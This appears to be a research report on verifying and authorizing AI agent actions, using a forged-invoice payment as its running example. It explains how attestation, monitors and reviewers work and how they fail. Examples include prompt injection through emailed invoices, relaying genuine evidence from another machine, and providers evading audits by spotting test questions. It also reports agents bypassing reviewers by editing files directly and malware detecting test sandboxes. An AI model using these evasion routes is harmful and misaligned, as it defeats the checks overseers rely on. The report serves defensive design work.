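### Protected hardware and the keys inside it

A trusted execution environment (TEE) makes that kind of alteration much harder. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a TEE as a region that the processor isolates even from the operating system and from the software that manages a cloud company's machines. Intel, AMD and Arm all have versions. The hardware measures what loads into the region and signs reports about it.

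A TEE can also protect a key that the agent needs for its work. Birkholz and colleagues describe a manufacturer that encrypts an AI model and releases the decryption key only to devices that pass attestation. The firm could protect the accounts agent's payment key in a similar way:

1. The TEE loads the agent and creates a temporary pair of keys, whose private half never leaves the TEE.
2. It sends the firm's key service signed evidence containing the agent's hash and the temporary public key.
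3. If the hash matches an approved version, the service encrypts the payment key so that only the temporary private key can decrypt it.
4. The agent signs its payments with the payment key.

The bank then doesn't have to examine the evidence for every payment, because a valid signature shows that approved software received the key. But the signature shows only that the software was approved when the service released the key, so the firm should replace the key often.

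Most large models run on graphics processors, which need protection too. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) describes Omega, a system that covers both an AMD processor and an Nvidia H100. Agents running in Omega took 7% longer on average than in ordinary virtual machines, and 36% longer than in containers, a lighter form of isolation. These figures don't include all of the design's overhead, because the prototype lacked the hardware barrier that should separate agents from the software supervising them.

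### Naming a program without measuring it

Many companies already give each running program a workload identity, a short-lived credential that names it. SPIFFE is an open standard for such credentials, and the IETF's WIMSE working group is developing formats that work across systems. The accounts agent could use one of these credentials to prove its name to the bank without a long-lived password.

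The system that issues the credential may check where the program is running, but it doesn't necessarily measure the model or its instructions. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) notes that an agent can present a correctly issued SPIFFE credential while running a compromised model. If someone at the firm adds "always accept updated bank details" to the system prompt, the agent's name and key stay the same.

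*Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (Nguyen and Husain, 2026) combines the two. It uses WIMSE formats for identity and the Entity Attestation Token, a standard evidence format, for the agent's configuration. The organization that runs the agent writes the approved model, tools and system-prompt hash into the agent's identity token. Each request then carries a signed report of what the agent is running now, and the organization that receives it checks the report against the token. Nguyen and Husain found no way to do this across organizations in the open-source tools they examined in October 2026.

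Shared formats for the verifier's results are less mature. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) lists the Entity Attestation Token in its references as a proposed standard from 2025, but two formats for results as still drafts in May 2026. Birkholz and colleagues consider a shared format more important for results than for evidence in the passport model, because many different services have to read the results.

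### What to measure in an agent

The hash of an ordinary program identifies most of what determines its behaviour. An agent's behaviour also depends on its model weights (the numbers that training produces), its system prompt, its tools, its permission settings and any enforcement layer (software outside the model that checks the agent's actions).

Current designs measure different parts of this list. ATI focuses on the agent's configuration, while Omega is designed to measure nearly everything. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) measures only the enforcement layer, so that developers can keep the agent itself private.

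| Component | Nguyen and Husain | Bodea and colleagues | Jin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Compares the running model with the approved one | Measured, along with any added weights | Not measured |
| System prompt | Hashed | Measured | Not measured |
| Tools | One tool, by the name of its code module and function | Measured | Only the code that controls access to them |
| Permission settings | Not measured, though separate checks enforce them | Measured | The guardrail's own settings |
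| Enforcement layer | Not measured | Measured | Measured |

Nguyen and Husain tested their checks in a simulation with five agent models. Without any defences, every attack that swapped the model succeeded, but the agents' own refusals stopped 27% of attacks that changed the system prompt and 81% of those that replaced a tool. With the configuration checks on, all attacks of all three types were stopped.

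Perfect scores are unsurprising when the test compares a changed value with the original. The simulation didn't test the harder problem of stopping someone who controls the computer from reporting the original value. Its comparisons ran in the same process as the agent, without hardware evidence or signed reports. They also covered only the first agent that a request reached, so an altered sub-agent could go unnoticed.

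Jin and colleagues put a publicly available guardrail in a trusted execution environment (TEE), then load the developer's private agent into the same TEE. The signed evidence contains the guardrail's measurement and a hash of the user's input and the agent's response. In their tests, verification caught all 10 changes to the guardrail's code, all 100 changes to the evidence and all 100 changes to the response. Responses took about a third longer on average, and the server cost 19 cents an hour instead of one cent.

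The guardrail was much less reliable than the proof that it had run. Llama Guard 3, a model that screens for unsafe content, caught only 54% of it in Jin and colleagues' test. A dishonest developer could also study the public guardrail to find ways around it, so the researchers warn against treating the proof as evidence of safety.

For a bank, the enforcement layer may be the most useful component to measure. If it is ordinary code that blocks payments to unfamiliar accounts, the bank can read the code and know what it will do. A hash of the model's weights isn't enough to predict how the model will respond to an unusual invoice.

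### Checking a model from the outside

Often there is no hardware evidence about the model. If the accounts agent rents its model from another company, a TEE around the agent can show which service the agent called, but not which weights that service used. The company could save money by substituting a cheaper model.

*CertClaim* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents a statistical test for whether a service that sells coding agents is running the model it claims to run. An auditor gives the service a set of coding tasks and some separate test questions, then compares its behaviour with that of the claimed model.

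This comparison is difficult because an honest provider may change the model's settings without changing the model. Three of the six earlier tests that Lu and colleagues examined rejected every honest service running Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B with reasoning mode off. CertClaim therefore starts with a list of configurations the provider may use and collects examples of the claimed model's behaviour in each.

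For each configuration *g*, the test calculates a p-value, *p*(*g*). A low value means the results would be surprising if the claimed model were running in that configuration. The auditor rejects the provider's claim only if:

largest *p*(*g*) ≤ 0.05

Suppose three configurations have p-values of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.40. The provider passes because the third configuration can explain the results. The same configuration has to explain all the evidence, so a substitute can't pass by matching one configuration's coding behaviour and another's test answers.

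This rule is designed to flag an honest provider at most 5% of the time. In one of the 18 experimental settings, the measured rate was 7.1%, which Lu and colleagues judged statistically compatible with the limit. When they adjusted the threshold to flag 1% of honest providers, the test detected 97% of substitutes on average. At that threshold, a service running the claimed model is about 33 times as likely to pass as one running a substitute (0.99 ÷ 0.03).

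Some substitutes are much harder to detect:

- For seven of the eight models, the test could catch at least 98% of substitutes without accusing any honest service in the experiment. For Mistral's Devstral, it caught 73%. Most of those it missed were blends of Devstral with a closely related model.
- When a provider sent only about a quarter of its traffic to a substitute, one batch of tasks caught between 71% and 100% of cases, depending on the claimed model. Four batches caught at least 87%.
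- If a provider recognized half of one type of test question and used the real model to answer them, detection of a compressed version of Qwen3.5-27B fell to 15%.

The bank couldn't run such an audit while a payment is waiting, but the firm could audit its supplier regularly. A good result would show which model the service was using during the audit, but not which one it used for the €4,800 payment. It also wouldn't verify the system prompt, because the permitted configurations can include several prompts.

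### What attestation says about the €4,800 payment

If the accounts agent answers the bank's challenge with complete, fresh evidence, the bank learns that a genuine processor loaded the approved model, system prompt, tools and enforcement layer. Swapping the model or rewriting the prompt would have changed at least one hash, and the bank could have refused.

An impostor who used a stolen token in an ordinary script would also fail. But if the accounts agent is a commercial product, the impostor could buy a copy and run it on genuine hardware, and that copy would produce the right hashes. Birkholz and colleagues give the similar example of a company that wants only its own laptops on its network, not every healthy laptop from the same manufacturer. The bank therefore also needs a key that belongs to this firm's copy of the agent.

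Attestation would not stop the genuine agent from paying the forged invoice. The agent's approved tools include an email reader, and the invoice arrived by email. Surapani and colleagues point out that an inbox is both a resource that an agent needs permission to read and a possible source of hostile instructions. The agent can read the fraudster's account number, accept it as correct and request the payment without any change to its software. Nguyen and Husain state explicitly that their attestation cannot stop instructions hidden in data.

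An overeager or mistaken agent would also pass attestation, as would a misaligned one with the approved weights. In these cases, authorized and unauthorized payments come from the same software, so the likelihood ratio is 1. Measuring the agent's inputs doesn't change this. Bodea and colleagues include a hash of the user's input in their evidence, but the hash of a forged invoice identifies the document without showing that it is forged.

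Some researchers want to attest behaviour instead. *Attestation is All You Need* (2026) proposes evidence that an agent's observed actions satisfy constraints based on its authorized job. For the accounts agent, a monitor could certify that every payment so far went to a known account. This would catch the payment to the fraudster only if someone had written that constraint.

Attestation could also make other evidence more believable. The bank has no reason to trust an unknown program's statement about where an account number came from. If the bank knows that a measured enforcement layer tracks the source of every value, it can give more weight to a report that the number came from an emailed invoice. That report would be a good reason to ask the manager, who otherwise might not learn where the number came from.

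### How the evidence can mislead

An attacker may be able to present genuine evidence from another computer. Suppose the attacker runs an altered agent and receives the bank's random number. The attacker passes the number to an approved agent on another computer, collects the signed evidence and presents it to the bank. The signature, hashes and random number are all valid, but the evidence describes the approved agent's computer rather than the attacker's.

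To prevent this, the TEE can include its own public key in the evidence, and the bank can require the matching private key to sign the payment. The fraudster can relay the evidence but can't sign with that key. The approved agent must also refuse to sign payments for strangers, or the fraudster could relay the signed payments too.

Reference values can be out of date in two ways. If the firm updates its agent on Monday and the verifier doesn't receive the new hash until Wednesday, the bank will refuse legitimate payments for two days. If the verifier keeps accepting an old version after someone finds a security flaw in it, an agent that an attacker can easily take over will still pass. The first problem could be common with hosted models, because their providers may change the software often.

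The evidence also depends on the hardware manufacturer. The verifier trusts a signature because the manufacturer vouches for the key, so anyone who steals keys from the factory can forge evidence. Jin and colleagues rely on Amazon, whose cloud service measures the code and protects the signing keys. This is convenient for a developer who already uses Amazon, but the bank has to trust Amazon as well.

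Even honest manufacturers make flawed processors. Researchers have repeatedly published attacks on TEEs, some of which recovered secrets by measuring side effects such as timing or by tampering with the machine. Bodea and colleagues exclude both kinds of attack from what Omega defends against. They proved that valid evidence comes from a genuine Omega system, but the proof assumes the hardware's attestation works. An attacker who extracts a signing key can forge evidence with any measurement until verifiers stop accepting that key. The risk is greater when the person who wants to cheat owns the computer, because they can open it and take as long as they need.

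Detailed evidence reveals information that the firm may want to keep private. It can identify the exact version of the agent's software, which helps an attacker choose a known flaw. With the passport model, the bank can receive only a short result, although the verifier still sees the underlying evidence. Birkholz and colleagues also mention Direct Anonymous Attestation, which lets a device prove that it belongs to a large approved group without identifying itself.

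### When the safety evidence no longer applies

Knowing which software is running helps the bank only if someone has good reason to trust that software. The firm may have tested the accounts agent for months with one model, but those tests are much weaker evidence of how the agent will behave after the supplier replaces the model.

*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) proposes narrowing an agent's authority automatically in such cases. Under the proposal, an agent's authority depends on the organization's policy and on evidence that is valid and also applies to the current situation. That authority can never exceed a ceiling the human principal has set.

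The system works as follows:

1. The organization records which evidence supports each part of the agent's authority, and the conditions under which that evidence applies.
2. When something changes, the system checks whether the change affects any of those conditions.
3. If some evidence no longer applies, the system recalculates the agent's authority under the existing policy.
4. If the authority has changed, the system increases a version number, which Shajari calls an epoch.
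5. The system rejects any waiting action that it approved under an earlier epoch. The agent has to request authorization again.

Attestation can trigger this process by revealing that the model has changed. The firm's policy might then cut the accounts agent's limit from €500 to €100 until someone tests the new model. A change in the outside world can also trigger the process, even if the agent's software stays the same.

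Shajari ran 48 automated tests of the proposal on a prototype trading agent connected to a simulated broker. In one scenario, the evidence supporting the agent covered only normal market conditions. The agent could place live orders of up to $10,000, within a ceiling of $30,000. When the market entered an unfamiliar state, the prototype removed the agent's access to live trading and allowed it only to propose simulated orders of up to $1,000, with human approval. The prototype restored the agent's earlier authority when the market returned to normal.

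In another scenario, the prototype approved an order, narrowed the agent's authority before the order went out, and then rejected the order without contacting the broker. As a control, Shajari changed a dashboard's colour theme, which correctly had no effect on the agent's authority.

These tests show that the prototype followed its rules in one domain, but not that the rules prevent losses. They also don't show that an outside broker could reject an outdated order after it had left the prototype. Shajari didn't test the proposed use of evidence about an agent's behaviour, such as signs that hidden instructions were influencing it.

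The system also responds only to conditions that someone has recorded. If the firm tested the accounts agent only on payments to familiar accounts and recorded that limitation, the system could require the manager's approval for the €4,800 payment, because payments to a new account number were not covered by the tests. If nobody had recorded the limitation, the new account number would not change the agent's authority.

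## Choosing and combining challenges

The bank can ask the accounts agent for four kinds of proof or have an automated reviewer judge the payment. The ratings below assume that an approval covers one exact payment, that the manager's limits name the allowed accounts, and that the agent offers no records to support its justification.

| Case | Human approval | Proof of delegation | Agent's justification | Attestation | Automated reviewer |
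|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overeager agent | Partial: the manager knows what she ordered, but may click through | Strong outside the limits, none inside them | Weak: sincere, but slanted towards paying | None: the approved software is running | Partial: Claude Code's reviewer missed 17% of such actions |
| Honest mistake | Partial: she can spot a wrong total if the screen shows it | Strong outside the limits, because the bank does the arithmetic | Partial: it may reveal the misunderstanding | None: the approved software is running | Weak, unless it knows the limits and who owns the target |
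| Prompt injection | Partial: a forged account number looks like any other | Strong outside the limits, because hidden text can't widen them | None: the attacker may dictate it | None: a forged invoice changes no software | Partial: it doesn't read the hidden text, but can't recognize a forged account |
| Misaligned model | Partial: the model can choose actions that look routine | Strong outside the limits, whatever the motive | None: the model can lie | None, unless someone swapped the model | Partial: it ignores the model's arguments, but can miss harm that looks ordinary |
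| Impostor with a stolen token | Strong, unless she approves the impostor's request by mistake | Strong if the credential needs the agent's key; otherwise it only caps the loss | None: the impostor writes it | Strong if the evidence identifies the firm's own copy | None if it runs in the agent's client, which the impostor bypasses |

Proof of delegation is the strongest of these against payments outside the manager's limits. The €4,800 payment is outside them, so the bank knows she didn't approve it in advance. It still has to decide whether to refuse the payment or find out if she wants it.

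### When a challenge is worth its cost

The choice depends on what each kind of error costs. Let *p* be the chance that an action is bad, *L* the loss if a bad action runs, and *B* the value lost by refusing a good one. Asking costs *c*, and the challenge has a miss rate *m* and a false-block rate *f*. The average costs are:

allow = *pL*

block = (1 − *p*)*B*

challenge = *c* + *pmL* + (1 − *p*)*fB*

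The last two terms are the cost of the bad actions it misses and of the good ones it refuses.

Suppose 1% of actions are bad and refusing a good one costs $20. Blocking then costs $19.80 on average, and allowing costs the same when *L* is $1,980. For smaller losses, allowing is cheaper than blocking. A challenge has the best chance of beating both options at exactly $1,980, and it does so only if:

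*c* < (1 − *p*)*B*(1 − *m* − *f*)

So even a free challenge is useless unless *m* and *f* add up to less than 1, which is the same as a likelihood ratio above 1. The table applies the rule to error rates from earlier sections, with assumed costs of $2 to ask a person and one cent to run a reviewer:

| Challenge | *m* | *f* | Cheapest option when the loss would be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt to a person | 86.4% | 3% | $1,907–$1,991 |
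| The same prompt after 50 others | 95% | 3% | Never |
| Screen that explains the consequence | 24.2% | 14.2% | $635–$6,200 |
| Reviewer, plainly dangerous commands | 11% | 0.4% | $10–$17,900 |
| Reviewer, unclear scope | 54% | 37% | $1,600–$2,300 |
| Reviewer, scope stated | 8% | 2% | $44–$24,200 |

The ordinary prompt is the best choice only within an $84 range, where it saves at most ten cents per action. If people have already answered 50 prompts, the bank should allow or block without asking.

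These rates come from different studies, and some rows combine error rates from different groups of actions, so the dollar figures are only illustrative. The range for unclear scope is especially doubtful because it comes from a small sample, in which Yang and colleagues found no statistically significant evidence that the reviewer could tell authorized actions from out-of-scope ones. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested an earlier version of Claude Code's reviewer on similarly ambiguous jobs. It missed 70.3% of the out-of-scope actions it evaluated and blocked 31.9% of the authorized ones. Those rates add up to more than 100%, so the challenge would not be worth using on such jobs even if it were free.

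The miss rate for the whole system was even higher, at 81.0%, because 36.8% of the actions that changed anything were file edits inside the project, which the system allowed without review. When agents couldn't find the usual command for a job, they often edited the underlying file instead. A bank that calculates *m* only from the payments its reviewer examines will similarly underestimate its losses if agents can make payments that bypass the reviewer.

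The burden that prompts place on users is also uncertain. In Yan's study, standing rules cut the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9 but didn't reliably reduce the total time people spent, including the time to write the rules.

The €4,800 payment is much riskier than an average action because the account is new. Suppose 20% of such payments are fraudulent, and the manager checks each one by phoning the supplier, which costs €10 of her time. She wrongly approves 5% of the forged invoices and wrongly refuses 5% of the genuine ones. The three options then cost:

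- €960 on average to allow the payment
- 80% of *B* to block it
- €58 plus 4% of *B* to challenge it

The challenge is cheaper than blocking if *B* is more than about €76. The bank should therefore refuse if refusal would only mean a €20 late fee, but ask the manager if the supplier would stop deliveries.

### Checks that fail together

Two checks can provide much stronger evidence than one if their errors are independent. If each has a likelihood ratio of 19, passing both multiplies the odds of the payment being authorized by 361. If the second check always gives the same result as the first, the combined ratio stays at 19.

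Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Commit Gates for Agentic AI*, measured what makes a second check useful. Their simulated agents proposed actions such as restarting jobs and changing access rights, often using outdated information. One small language model checked each proposal against a data source that could share the agent's outdated information, and it missed 75% of the unsafe proposals. The researchers then added a second check that used either the same model or a different one, and either the same data source or an independent one. An action went ahead only if both checks approved it.

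| Second check | Its own miss rate | Both would miss, if independent | Both missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model, same source | 75% | 57% | 74% |
| Different model, same source | 64% | 48% | 63% |
| Same model, independent source | 37% | 28% | 33% |
| Different model, independent source | 25% | 19% | 23% |

The third column multiplies the two miss rates. When both checks used the same source, the pair missed almost as many unsafe actions as the better check alone. An independent source helped far more than a different model did. The last option also rejected many safe proposals, because its second check alone rejected 63% of them.

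Zheng and colleagues designed the benchmark around faults that several sources could share, which favours an independent source. They couldn't reproduce the advantage in a separate test on financial documents.

Adding more models doesn't solve the problem. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to judge how pairs of sentences were related. The average correlation between their errors was 0.391, which gives:

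effective votes = 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

With the same correlation, even an unlimited number of models would be worth only about 2.6 independent votes. When all nine models agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges who agreed would almost never have been wrong. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten model judges were worth about 3.5 independent ones, and that changing the model family, prompt style or training seed did not eliminate the shared errors.

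The agent and its reviewer might also make the same errors. In *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026), two agents using the same model both failed on 36.3% of missions, compared with the 14.6% expected if their failures were independent. Some of the overlap could have arisen because the first agent handed its work to the second. The problem predates language models. *The Honest Quorum Problem* (2026) cites an experiment by Knight and Leveson showing that separately written versions of a program can fail together.

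A second check can also be of little use because it is weak. In Anthropic's experiment, the testers added little to the automated reviewer. Together they missed 10.4% of the dangerous commands, and they would still have missed 9.5% if their errors had been independent.

Two reviewers that read the same forged invoice are likely to make the same mistake. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026) argues more generally that different models can share one source of failure if they use the same faulty evidence. Calling the supplier on a number from the firm's own records provides better evidence because the fraudster would also have to control that phone line.

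### One sequence for the €4,800 invoice

The bank can run the cheap, reliable checks first and involve the manager only if they leave the question open:

1. The payment arrives with a signature from a key that the firm releases only to attested software. An impostor with a copied token can't produce this signature, so the bank would refuse.
2. The bank compares the payment with the manager's delegated limits. It would pay €480 to the usual account immediately, but €4,800 is too much and the account ending in 0962 is not on her list. If the payment also exceeded an absolute limit set by the firm, the bank would refuse it here.
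3. Ordinary code collects facts that the agent can't edit. Purchase order 2217 is for €4,800, the firm has always paid this supplier at an account ending in 7731, and the new number came from an emailed invoice.
4. An automated reviewer compares the payment with the manager's instructions and these facts, without reading the invoice or the agent's explanation. It can refuse the payment or pass it on to the manager, but it can't approve it.
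5. The manager's phone shows her the payment and the facts. She phones the supplier, then signs an approval for this exact payment or refuses it.
6. If she approves, the bank checks that her authority and the agent's are still valid, that the payment matches the approval, and that nobody has used the approval before. Then it sends the money.

The reviewer can't approve this payment alone because the manager never told the agent whether it may accept new accounts. In the earlier example, a reviewer with unclear scope was worth using only for losses up to about $2,300.

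The manager's approval also shouldn't automatically override the reviewer's refusal. Suppose an agent proposes 10,000 actions, of which 100 are dangerous. The reviewer with the 11% miss rate would stop 89 of the dangerous actions and about 40 good ones. If a person then judged those 129 refusals and approved 86.4% of the dangerous ones, 77 more would run in addition to the 11 the reviewer missed, or 88 of the 100. People would probably be more careful with a few requests marked as suspicious, but the bank shouldn't rely on that. If the reviewer refuses a genuine payment, the manager can log in and make it herself.

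Step 6 matters because the facts can change after the last check. To test this, Zheng and colleagues had another program change a real database just before the agent acted. Checks made beforehand could not prevent the resulting errors. A guard that checked some of the conditions in the same database transaction as the action prevented only the errors related to those conditions. A guard that checked all of them allowed no unsafe actions in 216 trials. A bank can use such a guard to check conditions in its own database, such as the manager's limit, but not to check whether the supplier has changed banks.

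### When nobody can answer

At three in the morning, the sequence stops at step 5. The agent's software first has to recognize that nobody is there. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) recommends deciding whether someone is there separately for each turn, based on what started it. If a single message from the manager marked the whole conversation as supervised, the agent would still count as supervised after she went to bed. During an unsupervised turn, the software should refuse anything that needs a person.

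Refusing an action is safe but can stop useful work. The alternative is to wait. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (2026), a specification for controlling agents, sets out rules for actions waiting for more information or checks. Actions that depend on a waiting action must wait too, while unrelated work should continue. The system must refuse the waiting action if time runs out, and must limit how many actions can wait at once. The accounts agent could therefore keep paying routine invoices overnight, but it couldn't tell the supplier that the €4,800 was on its way.

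Sometimes the system can find out what an action does by running it where it can't cause lasting harm. *Shall We Approve?* tests a system called Caper that does this for shell commands:

1. Caper saves a snapshot of the agent's isolated workspace, which has no network access.
2. It runs the command there, holds back the output and records the effects, such as changed files and attempts to connect to the internet.
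3. A language model compares a short report of the effects with the user's request.
4. If the model approves, Caper keeps the changes. Otherwise, it restores the snapshot and tells the agent why.

The researchers tested Caper on 102 tasks in which an ordinary-looking tool secretly deleted or overwrote files. Each task had a safe twin with the same request and command but a harmless tool. Harm occurred in 7.8% of the dangerous tasks with Caper and in at least 35.3% with each of the six existing systems. Caper blocked the command in only 1.0% of the safe twins. When the model predicted the effects instead of observing them, harm fell to 3.9%, but 61.8% of the safe twins were blocked. The median approval took 3.2 seconds, about the same as without the report.

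Undoing damage afterwards worked less well. YoloFS, a system by Zhong and colleagues, shows the agent a summary of its changes and lets it reverse them. The agent reversed them in 66 of the 102 dangerous tasks and left the damage in place in 33 of the other 36. Reversing changes also can't retrieve a password that has already left the computer.

A malicious program could evade Caper by detecting the test environment or delaying its harm until after the test. Simulating the €4,800 payment would show the bank that the money goes to the account ending in 0962, which it already knows, but not who owns that account.

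For a payment, the bank can instead hold the money until the manager approves. If the bank sent it at 9:00 unless she objected, it would be treating silence as consent, which might be acceptable only for a small payment that it could reliably recover.

*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) proposes classifying actions in advance by how far the system can compensate for them, and requiring explicit permission for those it can't reverse, such as sending an email. Under the cost rule, a reliable way to recover 90% of a payment would reduce *L* from €4,800 to €480. The bank shouldn't assume it can recover that much after fraud, because the recipient may move the money within minutes.

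### Designs that can do more than allow or block

Some software for running agents already has a response between allowing an action and denying it. Wang and colleagues found that administrators of Cursor, a coding program, can choose to allow an action, warn about it, require a step-up or deny it. AARM separates "step up", which waits for an approver, from "defer", which waits for more information or further checks.

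*Faramesh* (2026) uses a single "defer" state for both. A person's approval updates the information available to the system, which then evaluates the action again instead of running it directly. If the firm had cut the manager's limit while the payment was waiting, the system could still refuse it.

Tallam proposes six responses: pause, escalate, narrow, modify, defer and roll back. "Narrow" reduces the agent's authority before it continues, and "modify" rewrites the action. The bank would have to make any such change before the manager signed, because her approval would cover only the version she saw.

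Developers have measured parts of several designs:

| Design | What the developers measured | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues: a controller chooses which checks to run | With a target of at most 5% unsafe actions, 1.9% of proposals led to one, and 38.2% ended safely without a person | The unsafe share rose to 16–26% for unfamiliar kinds of fault |
| *Parallax* (2026): rules, then a classifier, then a language model, then a person | Of 280 blocked attacks, the rules stopped 43, the classifier 163, the language model 73 and the person 1 | A program simulated the person's answers |
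| *Agent-First Tool API* (2026): rules raise an action's risk level | In four weeks, the system escalated an average of 18.3% of calls that changed data, and 23 of 1,247 calls needlessly | These figures don't count dangerous calls that it failed to escalate |
| *Decentralized Granular Access Control for Agentic AI Systems in Critical Infrastructure* (2026): fixed permission limits | In eight months, it recorded no unauthorized writes and refused 0.3% of legitimate operations | An injected action within the limits probably wouldn't count as unauthorized |
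| Tallam: six responses at seven points in an agent's work | The core made decisions in microseconds and narrowed authority correctly in every trial | Tallam didn't test the full system with live agents |

*Toward a Science of Intent* (2026) suggests better measures for comparing these designs, including the share of escalations that were needed, the share of cases needing escalation that received it, and the human time spent per authorized action. If the 18.3% escalation rate for *Agent-First Tool API* applies to all 1,247 calls, the system escalated about 228. The 23 needless escalations are 1.8% of all calls but would be about 10% of escalations, and the second figure is closer to what an approver experiences.

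A bank also needs to know how often a dangerous action went ahead without a challenge. This is harder to measure because someone has to examine the unchallenged actions. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, reviewed research up to August 2026 and found much better evidence for the growing range of actions agents can take than for systems' ability to reliably authorize those actions, verify them or recover from mistakes.
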